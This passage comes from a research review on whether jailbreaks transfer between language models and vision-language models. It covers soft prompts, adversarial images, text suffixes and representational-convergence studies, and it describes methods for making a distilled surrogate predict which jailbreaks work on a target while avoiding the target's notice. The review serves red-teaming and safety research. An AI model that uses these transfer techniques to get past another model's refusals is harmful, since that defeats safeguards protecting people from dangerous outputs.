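where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation (or reflection), Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so R² averages 1/H. The average absolute value of R is about √(2/(πH)).

Gupta and colleagues tested language models with seven and eight billion parameters, which have H = 4,096. At that size, the average absolute value of R is about 1.2%. R is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network in the wrong direction.

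Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their own formula has it falling as 1/√H, so quadrupling the dimensions only halves it. The exponential fall applies to the probability of an unusually large transfer:

probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the harm transfers is at most about one in 390 million.

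### Same shape, different directions

If Q is a rotation, it leaves every distance and angle between representations unchanged, so the two networks have perfect representational similarity in the usual sense. Yet an attack on the first network's representation has about 1.2% as much effect on the second. Scores that compare only distances or angles within each model therefore can't show whether such an attack would transfer.

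Training may not fix the directions either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a two-layer linear network can solve a task perfectly. They could arrange the hidden layer's representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. In solutions that keep the weights as small as possible, the task and data fix how similar the representations of any two inputs are, but the whole arrangement can still rotate. They also found that networks must use these more constrained representations to be robust to noise in their weights, but not to be robust to noisy inputs. Pressure towards small weights or robustness to weight noise could therefore lead separately trained models to the same geometry without giving them the same directions. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations of nonlinear ones showed similar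 behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how representational and functional similarity are related. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), one generally can't expect scores for the two to correlate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead treats representational similarity as the strongest form of functional similarity, one that guarantees similarity on every task derived from the input.

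Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The 2026 paper is about whether two models preserve the information a task needs, while Braun and colleagues look at what the models output. The difference matters for jailbreaks because the attacker wants to defeat a model's refusal. Two language models could both represent that a request is harmful, and one could still answer it while the other refuses.

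### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues tested their account on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Using some of the classifiers as surrogates, they searched for a single change that would make the surrogates give 20 pictures from the same class a chosen wrong label. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the surrogates. Changes to the activations at a later layer mostly failed to transfer. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Allowing larger changes strengthened the attack on the surrogates but did not improve transfer.

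For language models, the researchers used *soft prompts*, which are series of vectors that are supplied directly to the model and need not correspond to any words. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. Almost none transferred. The attacks also varied widely between five runs on the surrogates themselves, which the researchers count as a limit on what the experiment can show.

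Soft prompts for harmless tasks also transfer poorly, so safety training is unlikely to be the main cause. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that soft prompts for retrieving facts carried over "extremely poorly" between models. Replacing each vector with the nearest word didn't solve this, and on one model accuracy fell from 48.26% to 1.21%. An attacker therefore can't count on a soft prompt still working once it is converted to text.

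Text prompts can transfer between models even when they make no sense to people. In *RLPrompt* (2022), optimised prompts that were often gibberish worked across different types of language model, though how well depended on both the source and the target model. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) took 100 mostly unintelligible prompts, optimised on Vicuna to produce the same answers as ordinary prompts, and tested them on other open and closed models. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half earned the top rating for answering the original question. These results show that different models can respond similarly to text far outside ordinary language, though the prompts weren't jailbreaks.

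Gupta and colleagues then got soft-prompt jailbreaks to transfer by using closely related models. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 such models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between them, often working as well as they did on the surrogate.

They compared the models' representations of 100 passages of text in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same passage point in the same direction. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the two models' patterns of similarity among the passages, so rotating one model's vectors doesn't affect it.

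| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA | Soft-prompt transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Independently trained | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost none |

Some independently trained pairs thus scored nearly as high on CKA as the siblings, even though their vectors pointed in unrelated directions. This is what the rotation model predicts. The highest CKA scores should be read with some caution, because the paper's printed formula omits the centring step. Without centring, a large component shared by all of a model's vectors can raise the score. The siblings also share nearly all their weights, so they would respond alike to almost any vector. The experiment shows that soft-prompt jailbreaks transfer between closely related models, but it can't show that aligned geometry alone is enough for transfer.

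Finally, the researchers returned to vision-language models and attacked them with text alone. They optimised a suffix on two models at a time from a set of 16 and tested it on the other 14. Success on the targets ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. Targets with the same language model as the surrogates tended to be more vulnerable, while the vision encoder made little difference. Text jailbreaks can therefore transfer between models that don't share image jailbreaks, but they don't always.

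### Whether an image counts as an input

Gupta and colleagues fit image jailbreaks into their account by classing them as attacks on representations. They argue that text is the language model's data and that a picture disturbs its activations, like an implant in a human brain.

The analogy is only partly convincing. The attacker changes pixels, which are an input to the vision-language model as a whole. The paper's proof implies that a picture that jailbreaks one model would jailbreak any other that computes the same function from pictures and text to answers. The failures to transfer therefore mean that the models compute different functions on these strange pictures, even if they describe ordinary ones similarly. Calling the picture an attack on representations only suggests where this difference arises.

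Measurements inside the models do suggest that the projector is responsible. Just after the projector, the vectors for the same picture pointed in different directions in every pair of models compared, even though CKA was high for some groups. By the last layer, models with the same language model represented the pictures very similarly. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attacks transferred.

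That last result is hard to reconcile with the soft-prompt experiments, since those vectors are in effect a soft prompt. It makes most sense if the surrogates and targets had closely related language models. The account is also untested on models like Chameleon, which have no projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Chameleon models represent images too differently, but they didn't measure this.

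Another possible explanation is the size of the search space. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a suffix of 20 tokens allows at most about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while their images allowed about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a space that large, a search can find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight models at once, without finding a weakness they share with others.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found direct signs of this overfitting. A very slight change to the surrogate's weights was enough to make an image jailbreak fail. The images also depended on fragile features in the model's early layers and, as the search went on, increasingly on fine pixel detail that carries little meaning. Images from a search designed to avoid this dependence transferred better, but the success rate on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 was at most 5%, even with 100 different images to try. On Gemini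 2.5 Pro it ranged from 6% to 19%.

If overfitting explains most of the failures, a better search should make images transfer without any change to the models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to this. A single image, made on one model, raised the attack's average success rate on five other open models from 6% to 52% on a standard set of harmful requests. On small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested on less harmful requests, it raised the average from 20% to 32%.

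The image was only partly responsible for the attack's success, because the researchers also changed the wording of the requests. On four of the open models, none of which had been used to make the image, the text alone succeeded 25% of the time, and adding the image raised this to 58%. When Cui and colleagues removed the limits on the search, the image again worked well on the surrogate but added little on other models.

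The successful images developed smooth, letter-like patterns. Cui and colleagues suggest that these transfer because vision-language models generally learn to read text in pictures. If so, the image works through an ability the models share, as a typed jailbreak does, even if their projectors represent the image in different directions. This would explain the earlier failures, because unrestricted searches tend to find arbitrary pixel patterns, and projectors make models respond differently to those patterns.

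### Which attacks would gain from closer geometry

Soft prompts and direct changes to activations would gain the most, because they work only if the two models' internal directions match or the attacker knows how one set maps onto the other. In the simple model, an attacker who knows Q can add Q⁻¹δ to the second network's representation instead of δ. The output then changes by w̃·Q⁻¹δ = w·δ, so the attack regains its full effect.

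Such maps exist for real models. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) learned to project soft prompts for harmless tasks from one language model into another. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) did so by describing each vector relative to reference points available in both models. Researchers have also tried learned maps on refusal directions. If models converge on the same geometry up to a rotation, these maps should become simpler and more accurate.

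None of this gives an outsider a direct attack on a closed model. Chat products accept text and pictures but don't let users insert vectors into the model's activations, and fitting a map usually requires seeing the target's internal vectors. Someone with that much access could normally attack the target itself without a surrogate. Gupta and colleagues speculate that, if representations keep converging, one attack on representations might eventually work on every model, but using it against a closed model would still require a way to change that model's activations.

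A typed jailbreak can transfer between models that respond similarly to the inputs it uses, even if their internal representations differ. Convergence could still help indirectly, if models that represent requests more similarly also make the same mistakes in refusing them. An uploaded picture can transfer under the same condition, but current projectors make models' responses less uniform for pictures than for text. If developers adopted the same vision components and trained them in the same way, image jailbreaks could transfer better even without the language models becoming more alike.

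## Whether language models' representations are converging

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for premise 3, that AI models are converging, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that even networks trained very differently are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a model that learned enough from either would end up representing the world that cast them.

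Attacks could transfer just as well if models' representations converged on the same mistakes instead of on reality, so an attacker only needs the models to converge with each other.

### How to measure similarity

Two models can arrange their inputs identically even if their vectors differ in length and, as the rotation example showed, in direction. Researchers therefore give both models the same n inputs and compare the arrangements.

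*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* counts shared neighbours. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in model A, and N_B(i) the k closest in model B. Then

overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the inputs that appear on both lists. The distances to those neighbours make no difference.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Gupta and colleagues used to compare language models, takes in every pair of inputs, and distances do matter. For each model, one subtracts the average vector and then fills a table K with the inner product of every pair of vectors, which is large when both are long and point the same way. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers:

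CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²)

Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA both run from 0 to 1, but they can differ widely for the same pair of models. Suppose model A places six words on a line, with "cat" and "dog" at 0 and 1, "car" and "bus" at 10 and 11, and "rose" and "tulip" at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the vehicles with the flowers. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1, but CKA is 0.25.

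Two models can also have a high CKA score but no nearest neighbours in common, because CKA mostly reflects the broad layout of the inputs, while neighbour overlap reflects fine distinctions. For example, one model might place eight inputs in two distant groups, at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and at 100, 101, 103 and 104. If a second model swaps the middle two inputs of each group, every input gets a new nearest neighbour and the overlap falls to zero, but CKA stays above 0.99.

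### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 image models by how many of 19 standard tasks they could solve, then measured how much the models in each group agreed on which of 1,000 photographs were most similar to each other. The strongest models resembled one another most, while the weak models varied. This supports the earlier concern about old surrogates, since a weak open model may not have representations similar to those of strong models.

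The researchers also compared image models with language models by giving the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models, and they also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Neither experiment compared language models with each other, which is the comparison that matters for jailbreaks. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work on similarity between text models, but their own main results are about images, or images and text.

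They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose training leaves less room for differences.
- **More capacity.** If one representation is best, larger models are more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

These pressures act on what a model learns about the world from its data, and less clearly on the safety training that follows.

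For an idealised case, Huh and colleagues also derived the endpoint. They considered *contrastive* models, which learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the inner product of two observations a and b approaches

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If pictures and sentences both capture everything about the underlying events, these probabilities are the same for both, so both models learn the same table of inner products. Real captions leave a lot out, and the similarity between language and image models rose when the researchers used longer, more detailed ones, as this account predicts.

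The paper acknowledges that models can't converge on information that only some of them receive, that specialised systems may not converge at all, and that robotics has shown less convergence than vision and language. Some similarity may also reflect researchers' shared preferences and hardware. Neighbour overlap between image and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. The researchers chose this measure after early tests with CKA showed only a very weak trend.

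### Chance similarity in larger models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

A representation's width, its number of dimensions d, can inflate measured similarity. With thousands of dimensions and only about a thousand inputs, two unrelated models will match in some respects by chance. The chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is of order d/n, where n is the number of inputs, and is about 0.5 for pure noise when d equals n. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is low in absolute terms but about 16 times chance.

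The other is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of 1,024 scores produced by chance is usually higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They paired each picture with a random caption, recomputed the scores for all layers, and kept the best one. After many shuffles, they took a threshold τ that chance would exceed only 5% of the time and converted the real score s into

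calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would fall to 0.2, while an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of image and language models on 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations matched those of image models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. The researchers therefore proposed an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because a shared global layout implies shared neighbourhoods, but not the reverse.

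Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They model each input as having a small set of attributes, such as being furry or being a vehicle. Good models agree on which attributes an input has but give them different weights. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every good model, while longer distances vary between models. They also doubt that random matches explain why wider models score higher on CKA. In their view, extra dimensions let a model keep its attributes more distinct, which would make the similarity partly real.

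### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration can itself make global convergence disappear. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because it depends on how many dimensions each layer effectively uses. After shuffling, the best score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, even if other layers gave the best real match. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration lowers large models' scores too much.

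They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with image models. A correlation of 1 means that similarity always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
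| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated trend had the same direction in all four families. The trends were also almost unchanged for a version of CKA whose chance level is zero by construction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is weak for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA because they had only three sizes of each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

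Even the neighbour trend depends on technical choices. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activation values before measuring distances. When Shi and colleagues did the same, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. Without that step, both fell as size increased, with trends of −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for overlap.

The measured agreement between models also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that image and language models stop sharing nearest neighbours when the set of inputs is much larger. Each model finds a closer match for a given input, but the two matches differ. Shi and colleagues saw the median overlap fall from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384, partly because the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer together in a larger set, which makes the test stricter. Relative to chance, however, agreement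 grew, from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. Copies of one small language model trained from different random seeds lost hardly any overlap as the set grew.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, arguing that models converge on global relationships as well as local ones, though not on exact distances. For each model, the researchers connected all the inputs into a tree by repeatedly joining the closest unconnected groups, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. Shi and colleagues object that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree largely repeats the local measure.

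For premise 3, there is fairly good evidence that stronger models share more neighbours, but the evidence for any broader claim is unsettled. Most of the evidence still compares language models with image models.

### How alike language models are

Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 open language models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They ranked the distances between sentences in each model, then computed the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. The correlation averaged about 0.53 over all distances but only about 0.10 for the closest sentences. Part of the drop may be statistical, since correlations are usually weaker over a narrow range of values.

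This is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' finding that more capable models agree more about neighbours. Agreement can grow and still be low, and for jailbreaks its level matters as much as its trend.

Similarity between models also depends on the text. Wu and Khosla found less similarity on lists of words and on sentences with nonsense words in place of real ones. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree less about rare words than about common ones. The attack suffixes of Zou and colleagues are nearly gibberish, so similarity on ordinary sentences may overstate how alike models are on such attacks. Still, gibberish prompts have transferred between models, so low similarity on unusual text doesn't rule out transfer.

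### Reading the prompt and producing the answer

A jailbreak could change how a model interprets a request, for example by disguising a harmful question as fiction. It could also change how the model answers, as Zou and colleagues' suffixes did by making the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. If models interpret prompts similarly but produce answers differently, attacks that change the interpretation should transfer better than attacks that change the answer.

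Usama and Chang (2026) found such a split in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. In the 14 smaller models, CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

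Pairs of models had more similar representations on problems where they gave different answers than on problems where they gave the same one, with centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores of 0.951 and 0.906. Their representations were also more similar on problems that most models failed than on those most models solved, except in mathematics.

Untrained networks with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Chance could have inflated both figures, because the representations have more dimensions than there were problems. But neighbour overlap, which had a chance level below 0.01, was also higher for untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes models' representations less similar.

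A high similarity score doesn't prove that models are converging. Two untrained networks may have similar representations simply because prompts with similar wording produce similar activations in almost any network. This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that trained models become more alike as they become more capable. Training could replace that superficial similarity with a smaller amount of similarity based on meaning.

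The sharp drop in CKA after the decision point also calls for caution. Another comparison in the same paper found a CKA of 0.917 between the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with a drop to 0.274. The result may depend heavily on where one divides the network.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found much more agreement on the output side. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these directions for 1,456 words. The similarity between models, measured by CKA and corrected for chance, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it almost to zero. The models' late-layer activations for the same words had a CKA of 0.76.

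These arrangements matched well enough for one model's directions to work in another. The researchers fitted a rotation between the models on some of the words, used it to carry across the directions for other words, and pushed the second model towards those words. The rotation achieved 92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map. An attack on internal representations would need this kind of map between models.

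The two studies may be measuring different things. Murphy and Brostow averaged over many ordinary passages to find how directions affect words in general, while Usama and Chang recorded activations on particular reasoning problems. Models could use similar directions for "yes" and "no" and still answer a hard question differently, and the same could be true of refusals.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for a difference between layers. It treats text as a hierarchy, with abstract meaning at the top and particular words at the bottom. The best way to predict the next word is then to infer the meaning from the words so far and work back down to a word. In both the theory and the trained networks, a sentence and its translation have the most similar representations in the middle layers. The theory doesn't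 directly predict the drop that Usama and Chang found, because their models all used the same language for input and output.

Murphy and Brostow's similarity scores also levelled off in models above about one billion parameters. On this measure, small open models may already be about as close to other models as larger ones are, but further scaling may not make models any more similar. None of these experiments tested jailbreaks, and any typed attack has to work through both how the model reads the prompt and how it produces the answer.

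### What outsiders can measure in closed models

Outside researchers can't calculate CKA or neighbour overlap for a closed model's internal layers, because its interface doesn't reveal those layers' activations. Any claim that closed models have converged with open ones is therefore an inference from results on open models.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing it in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They compared eleven models, including Llama and Qwen models with published weights and three closed ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The interfaces to these closed models report the probabilities of a few likely next words. For a yes-or-no question, that is enough to calculate the *log-odds*

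ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which equal the component of the model's final representation along a single direction. An outsider thus gets one number out of the thousands that make up the representation.

The researchers asked each model 3,270 questions about short passages and measured how well one model's log-odds predicted another's. To measure how much each sentence influenced the answer, they removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They compared models on both the log-odds and these changes using squared correlations, so 1 means that one model's numbers perfectly predict the other's. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

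| Comparison | Agreement on answers | Agreement on influence |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Open with closed models, removing sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs, removing single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Only questions where "yes" is right | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Only questions where "no" is right | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes" is right and both models get it right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
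| "No" is right and both models get it right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Overall, the models agreed more about the answer than about which parts of the input led to it. But the lower rows show that much of the agreement on answers came from both models separating "yes" questions from "no" questions. Among questions with the same right answer, the two kinds of agreement were nearly equal. When both models were right, they agreed more about which parts of the input mattered than about how strongly to favour the answer.

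Agreement on influence matters more for transfer than the other kind of agreement, because transfer relies on the same changes to the input moving both models' outputs. The median of 0.404 between open and closed models suggests that they share some of these sensitivities but far from all. The lower figure for single words suggests that attacks that swap one token at a time may transfer less well. But low agreement doesn't rule out transfer, since image attacks transferred between classifiers whose gradients were almost at right angles.

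Averages also hide large differences between prompts in how well an open model predicts a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time.

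The test involved reading comprehension, not refusals, and deleting text instead of adding it. The closed models tested are also no longer current. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces don't provide word probabilities.

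## Whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer

Convergence between models would help attackers only if greater similarity makes attacks transfer better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They measured how similarly the models represent harmless prompts and how well jailbreaks transferred between them, then made some of the models more alike to see whether transfer increased. The paper is a revised version of their 2025 study, with a new title and an added comparison of different kinds of jailbreak.

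### Strength, success and transfer

The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues used a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, which combines 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a fully helpful and harmful reply).

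If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores for one prompt on one model, then

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Strength measures how reliably a prompt gets past the model's safeguards, and success measures whether an attacker who keeps trying would get through at all. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1, so a test with a single answer per prompt could have produced either score.

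Ten answers may still be too few to reveal that a model occasionally gives harmful ones. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described later work that sampled 10,000 answers to each harmful request without using a jailbreak. Some requests got a harmful answer only once in 1,000 or 5,000 tries.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model 10,000 everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, four fifths of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. Their score, J, is the number of neighbour links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. This gives lower values than the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used. The conversion to their measure is

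shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

Few pairs of models scored above J = 0.5, which means sharing 67 of 100 neighbours. Chance alone would give about one.

To measure transfer, the researchers tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, counting a success score above 0.5 as a success. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. Because similarity between two models is the same in both directions, they averaged the AUROCs from using each model as the source.

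### What the 190 pairs showed

No highly similar pair of models had a low transfer score. Scores for dissimilar pairs varied widely, and some were high. So in this set of models, high similarity was sufficient but not necessary for predictable transfer.

The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive releases of Llama at the same size.

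Angell called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for whatever drives transfer. Model family is an obvious candidate. Pairs from the same family tended to be more similar, and such models may share training data or be distilled from one another. They also usually get their safety training from the same company, which alone could give them the same gaps in their refusals. Capability could also matter, because two strong models can both follow a complicated jailbreak that confuses a weak one, and strong models tend to have more similar representations.

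The AUROC measures how well one can predict which jailbreaks will work, not how many do. Suppose only 20 of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, and they are the 20 strongest on the source. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, but an attacker who tried the source's 2,000 strongest jailbreaks on the target would succeed only 1% of the time. This example is plausible, since Angell described the success rates in the study as "pretty low".

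Pooling 33 strategies can also hide the failure of a single one. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that suffixes optimised on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did not reliably work on the other. One would expect these two models to be similar, but neither was among the 20, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the pattern.

### Making a surrogate more like its target

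Angell and colleagues then used distillation to change the similarity between models. They chose a target model, the *teacher*, and trained a smaller model from another family, the *student*, on the teacher's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the teacher a harmful request, since a real attacker might want to avoid attention.

Further training of almost any kind tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers mixed 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training into the training data. Without them, Angell said, the student no longer refused anything.

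The experiment used three pairs:

- Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) taught Qwen 2.5 (7 billion).
- Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) taught Llama 3.2 (3 billion).
- Gemma 2 (27 billion) taught Qwen 2.5 (14 billion).

In the Gemma pair, J rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. In the other two pairs, J rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training, and similarity then levelled off. Distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that a student's capacity limits how far distillation can align it with its teacher, and note that small models in a family are often already distilled from larger ones.

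The rise in J may overstate how much more alike the models became on other text, because the researchers compared them on 10,000 prompts from the Alpaca instructions that the students trained on.

The researchers tested transfer in two ways, and it rose in both tests for all three pairs. In one test, they took the benchmark jailbreaks that were strong on the student and computed their average success on the teacher. They repeated this for several minimum strengths, from 0.5 to 0.9. The gains were small for the two smaller pairs and larger for the Gemma pair.

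This rise came from a change in which prompts were strong on the student. The same prompts worked on the teacher before and after, because the prompts were fixed and nobody retrained the teacher. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on the student and 400 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 40%. If the student learns to refuse 200 of the 600 that the teacher refuses, the rate becomes 400 out of 800, or 50%, so the student becomes a better guide to which jailbreaks an attacker should try.

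Something like this happened with AIM, a well-known jailbreak that has the model play an amoral character. Before distillation, its average strength was almost 0.9 on the Qwen student and much lower on the Llama teacher. After distillation, the student resisted it far better, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Angell presented this as an interesting single case and didn't draw broad conclusions from it, but it suggests that a student can pick up its teacher's resistance as well as its weaknesses.

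In the other test, the researchers made new attacks by running a suffix search like that of Zou and colleagues on each student before and after distillation, then tried the suffixes on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better at every strength threshold. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% in relative terms for larger ones, and greater still for the largest. This is stronger evidence than the first test because the distilled students yielded new attacks. But the test covers only one kind of attack, and each distillation was a single training run with one group of settings.

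### What else distillation changed

One version of the abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* states that raising similarity "causally increases transfer", while the published version has "systematically" instead of "causally". The weaker word fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows that training a student on a teacher's harmless answers makes the student a better surrogate, but doesn't show that the change in representations is the reason.

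Distillation trains the student to give the teacher's answers, so it most directly increases functional similarity. As a by-product, it also makes the two models' representations more similar. The student also picks up the teacher's style, such as its usual opening words and how it lays out an answer. Any one of these changes could improve transfer on its own.

Style could matter a lot in the suffix test. A suffix search needs a target text, which is the answer it tries to make the model give. The researchers produced this text by switching off the student's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, and letting it respond. After distillation, that response would sound more like the teacher. The search would then look for a suffix that produces an answer in the teacher's style, which the teacher may be more likely to give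 regardless of its internal geometry.

The teacher's harmless answers could also carry traces of its safety behaviour. Researchers call a related effect *subliminal learning*. In Angell's example, a model prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also develops a preference for owls. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much undesirable behaviour passes to students through harmless data alone. If refusal habits pass to students this way, a student could inherit its teacher's specific safety gaps directly, and the rise in neighbour overlap would be a side effect.

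Transfer did not follow the same curve as similarity during training, so the timing doesn't establish whether similarity causes transfer either. Angell and colleagues think the curves differed because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it also means that their measure misses something that affects transfer. They chose the layer because it predicted transfer best, so the original correlation is probably somewhat stronger than it would be at a layer chosen in advance.

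A better control would be to train the same student on answers from an unrelated model and check whether jailbreaks still transferred better to the original target. If they did, the extra training would be responsible, not the resemblance to the teacher. A listener at the talk asked a similar question about the student that had learned to resist AIM, and Angell replied that he didn't think there was enough evidence to tell the explanations apart. A harder experiment would be to align two models' representations without changing their answers.

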